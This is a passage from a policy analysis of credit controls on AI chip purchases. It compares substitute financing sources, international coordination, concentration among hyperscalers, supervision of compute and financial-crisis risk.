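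### The substitutes compared

The amounts below overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

| Substitute | Rule it gets around | Main cost | Possible supply in 2026 | Extra rule needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cash | Every limit on credit | Lower reserves and payouts to shareholders | $543 billion at five companies in nine months, nearly all of it already needed | Cap or licence on purchases |
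| New shares | Limits on debt; minimum deposits | Existing owners hold a smaller share | About $182 billion of plans at Meta and Alphabet, much of it for later years | Ban on chip makers buying shares; cap on purchases |
| Customer prepayment | Loan limits; deposits, if prepayments count towards them | Customer may lose its money | $10 billion at Nebius; $11.4 billion at Oracle in one quarter | Count large prepayments as credit |
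| Customer buys the chips | Any rule on the neocloud | Neocloud loses the profit on the chips | Part of the cash and share money above | Cap on each company's purchases |
| Renting | Rules on the user's borrowing | Landlord's profit | $40 billion for SpaceX, over the life of the lease | Deposit from the chips' owner; limits on remote access |
| Private credit | Limits on banks | Higher interest | About $200 billion a year from direct lenders, to all industries | Cover every lender |
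| Foreign banks | Limits on domestic lenders | Fees and currency risk | $7.9 billion at Société Générale | Make sellers check deposits; agree rules with other countries |
| Sovereign funds | Limits on lenders; minimum deposits | Political conditions | Part of MGX's $49 billion | Agreement with the fund's government |
| State credit | Foreign limits on debt | Losses for the state or its banks | Unknown | Limits on chip sales |
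| Crypto-based lending | Limits on banks and registered funds | 7–15% interest and a 3% fee | Little more than $1 billion | Make sellers check deposits |
| Other makers' chips | Rules on named sellers | Slower chips or new software | About 390,000 H200 equivalents from Huawei | Performance threshold; limits on chipmaking equipment |

Most of the large sums that could replace restricted financing belong to companies that wouldn't need a replacement for long. A neocloud without a strong customer can't use Meta's shares or Microsoft's cash, and few customers would prepay a company that might fail. Many of the affected companies can therefore go without financing even when the total supply of substitutes looks ample.

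### One country or several

A single country can do more by regulating chip sellers than by regulating lenders. If the United States told its own banks and funds to require a 50% deposit, a neocloud could ask a bank in Paris or Singapore for the usual 80% loan. If it instead barred Nvidia from delivering until the buyer had paid half from its own money, the location of the bank wouldn't matter. The buyer could still cheat by having its parent company borrow abroad and pass the money on as equity. American officials would struggle to check a foreign parent's loans, so they would need help from the parent's home regulators.

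An agreement among several countries to limit lenders would add most where their lenders are already active. According to Yu, the Singaporean banks DBS and UOB arranged a loan worth $378 million, in Indonesian rupiah, for a three-data-centre campus that DayOne is developing. A rule shared by the United States and Singapore would have covered that loan, whereas an American limit alone wouldn't have.

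Japan's financial regulator has increased its supervision of lending to AI data centres, so lenders may have to report some of the necessary information anyway. But Japan wants to protect its banks from losses, so it might stop cooperating once they had made their loans safer, even if compute was still growing. Countries would also be tempted to stay out of an agreement because their banks could charge more to borrowers whom other countries had turned away. Britain and France faced a similar temptation when they lent to the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

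The most useful group of countries would probably be the United States, Japan, Singapore, the main European countries and the United Arab Emirates. China is unlikely to join, but at first its absence would matter less than its lending capacity suggests. Chinese banks can lend plenty of yuan, but their customers still can't get more American chips than Washington and Beijing allow. Huawei's estimated output is also small next to the four hyperscalers' planned capital spending of $720–740 billion, though that figure also includes buildings and other equipment.

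A control that lasted for years would be riskier. Chinese factories could increase production while American and allied purchases slowed, so a general slowdown would become one that affected only America and its allies. The risk is smaller if the control is short or aimed at particular Chinese buyers.

### Who gains

The tighter credit of autumn 2026 suggests that hyperscalers would gain from a control. They had issued $296 billion of bonds by early November, more than Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year. Investors did charge them more, but the gap between the interest rates on their ten-year bonds and on US government debt widened by only about half a percentage point during the year. Sales of securities backed by American data centres, by contrast, fell 19.9% in the latest three months from a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

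The hyperscalers barely changed their plans. In late October, after the sell-off in CoreWeave's bonds, Meta raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside facilities were late. 王 writes that the industry expects the largest companies' capital spending to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027.

The research firm Gartner predicts that a shortage of money will force more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Musk, who runs a competitor, has also predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among them, Asianet Newsable reports. If stronger companies bought the failed neoclouds, most of the chips would keep running under new owners.

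A credit control would further concentrate compute among hyperscalers. Suppose hyperscalers buy 70 of every 100 units of compute, neoclouds buy 30, and a control halves the neoclouds' purchases to 15. If hyperscalers buy the other 15 units, their share rises to 85% and the build-out doesn't slow. If nobody buys them, the control succeeds in slowing the build-out, but the hyperscalers' share rises almost as much, to 82%, because the total falls to 85 units.

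These shares exaggerate the change in who uses the chips, because neoclouds already rent much of their capacity to large companies. Meta has committed $35 billion to CoreWeave through 2032. If Meta bought those chips itself, it would control about as much computing power as before. Developers would lose more access if they now rent from neoclouds because hyperscalers charge more or give them lower priority.

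New developers would also need more cash at the start. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $24.5 million at the August price of $2.80 per GPU-hour. A start-up that pays monthly needs about $2 million for the first payment. If its neocloud can no longer borrow and asks for the whole year in advance, the start-up needs $24.5 million before it has trained anything, an amount Google or Meta could easily pay.

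### Whether fewer buyers are easier to supervise

Supporters of a control could argue that this concentration helps with safety, since officials can inspect a few large companies more easily than hundreds of small ones. They would be right, at least about finding the chips. The four hyperscalers publish audited accounts, own much of their hardware and have a great deal to lose from breaking American law. A supervisor that checked their deliveries and data centres would cover most new compute without tracing a chain of small companies like Megaspeed's.

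This argument is less convincing when applied to how the chips are used, because a hyperscaler rents computing power to a very large number of customers. Tan says that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. A government would still need rules requiring providers to identify large customers and report large training runs. With those rules, it could also supervise neoclouds, though at a higher cost.

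A credit control also moves purchases from companies that borrow to companies that pay cash. Officials would have fewer buyers to track, but they would lose lenders' records as a source of evidence. They could replace those records by requiring chip makers to report every large sale, but then much of the benefit would come from the reporting rule rather than from having fewer buyers.

Large companies are also harder to restrain when they disagree with the government. If three companies owned nearly all frontier compute, officials might hesitate to suspend one of them, because hospitals, banks and government departments would depend on its cloud. A neocloud with 20,000 chips has much less bargaining power.

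### Whether less debt prevents a financial crisis

The case for less debt is strongest for minimum deposits on new loans. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers that later fall in value to $50 million, and its customer stops paying. If the company borrowed $80 million and has repaid nothing, the lender loses $30 million. If the company had been required to put down half, it would have borrowed only $50 million and the lender would lose nothing. The company's shareholders would lose more money, but they can't demand it back, so their losses are less likely to spread to other companies.

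A deposit doesn't make the financial system safer if someone borrows the money for it. A private fund might invest $30 million of equity in the company and borrow that $30 million from a bank. The company's accounts would show less debt, but the banking system would still have $80 million at risk across the two loans. SGGP reports a similar warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that risk can spread when banks lend both to AI projects and to the investors who hold those projects' debt. A deposit rule would need to cover both loans to reduce this risk.

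Customers who prepay a neocloud take on the risk that it fails. Microsoft could survive losing a $1 billion prepayment this way, but a start-up that had paid for a year of computing might fail too.

A sudden ban on new debt could cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. In October the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a 60% chance of default, according to The Daily Upside. That price includes a risk premium, so the true chance was probably lower, but a company in that position depends on lenders continuing to refinance its debt. If a government stopped them, the company might default on debts it could eventually have repaid, and its creditors might sell its chips into a market with few buyers. Letting companies refinance existing debt, and requiring higher deposits only on new purchases, would avoid most of that danger. It would also let companies keep running the chips they already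 own.
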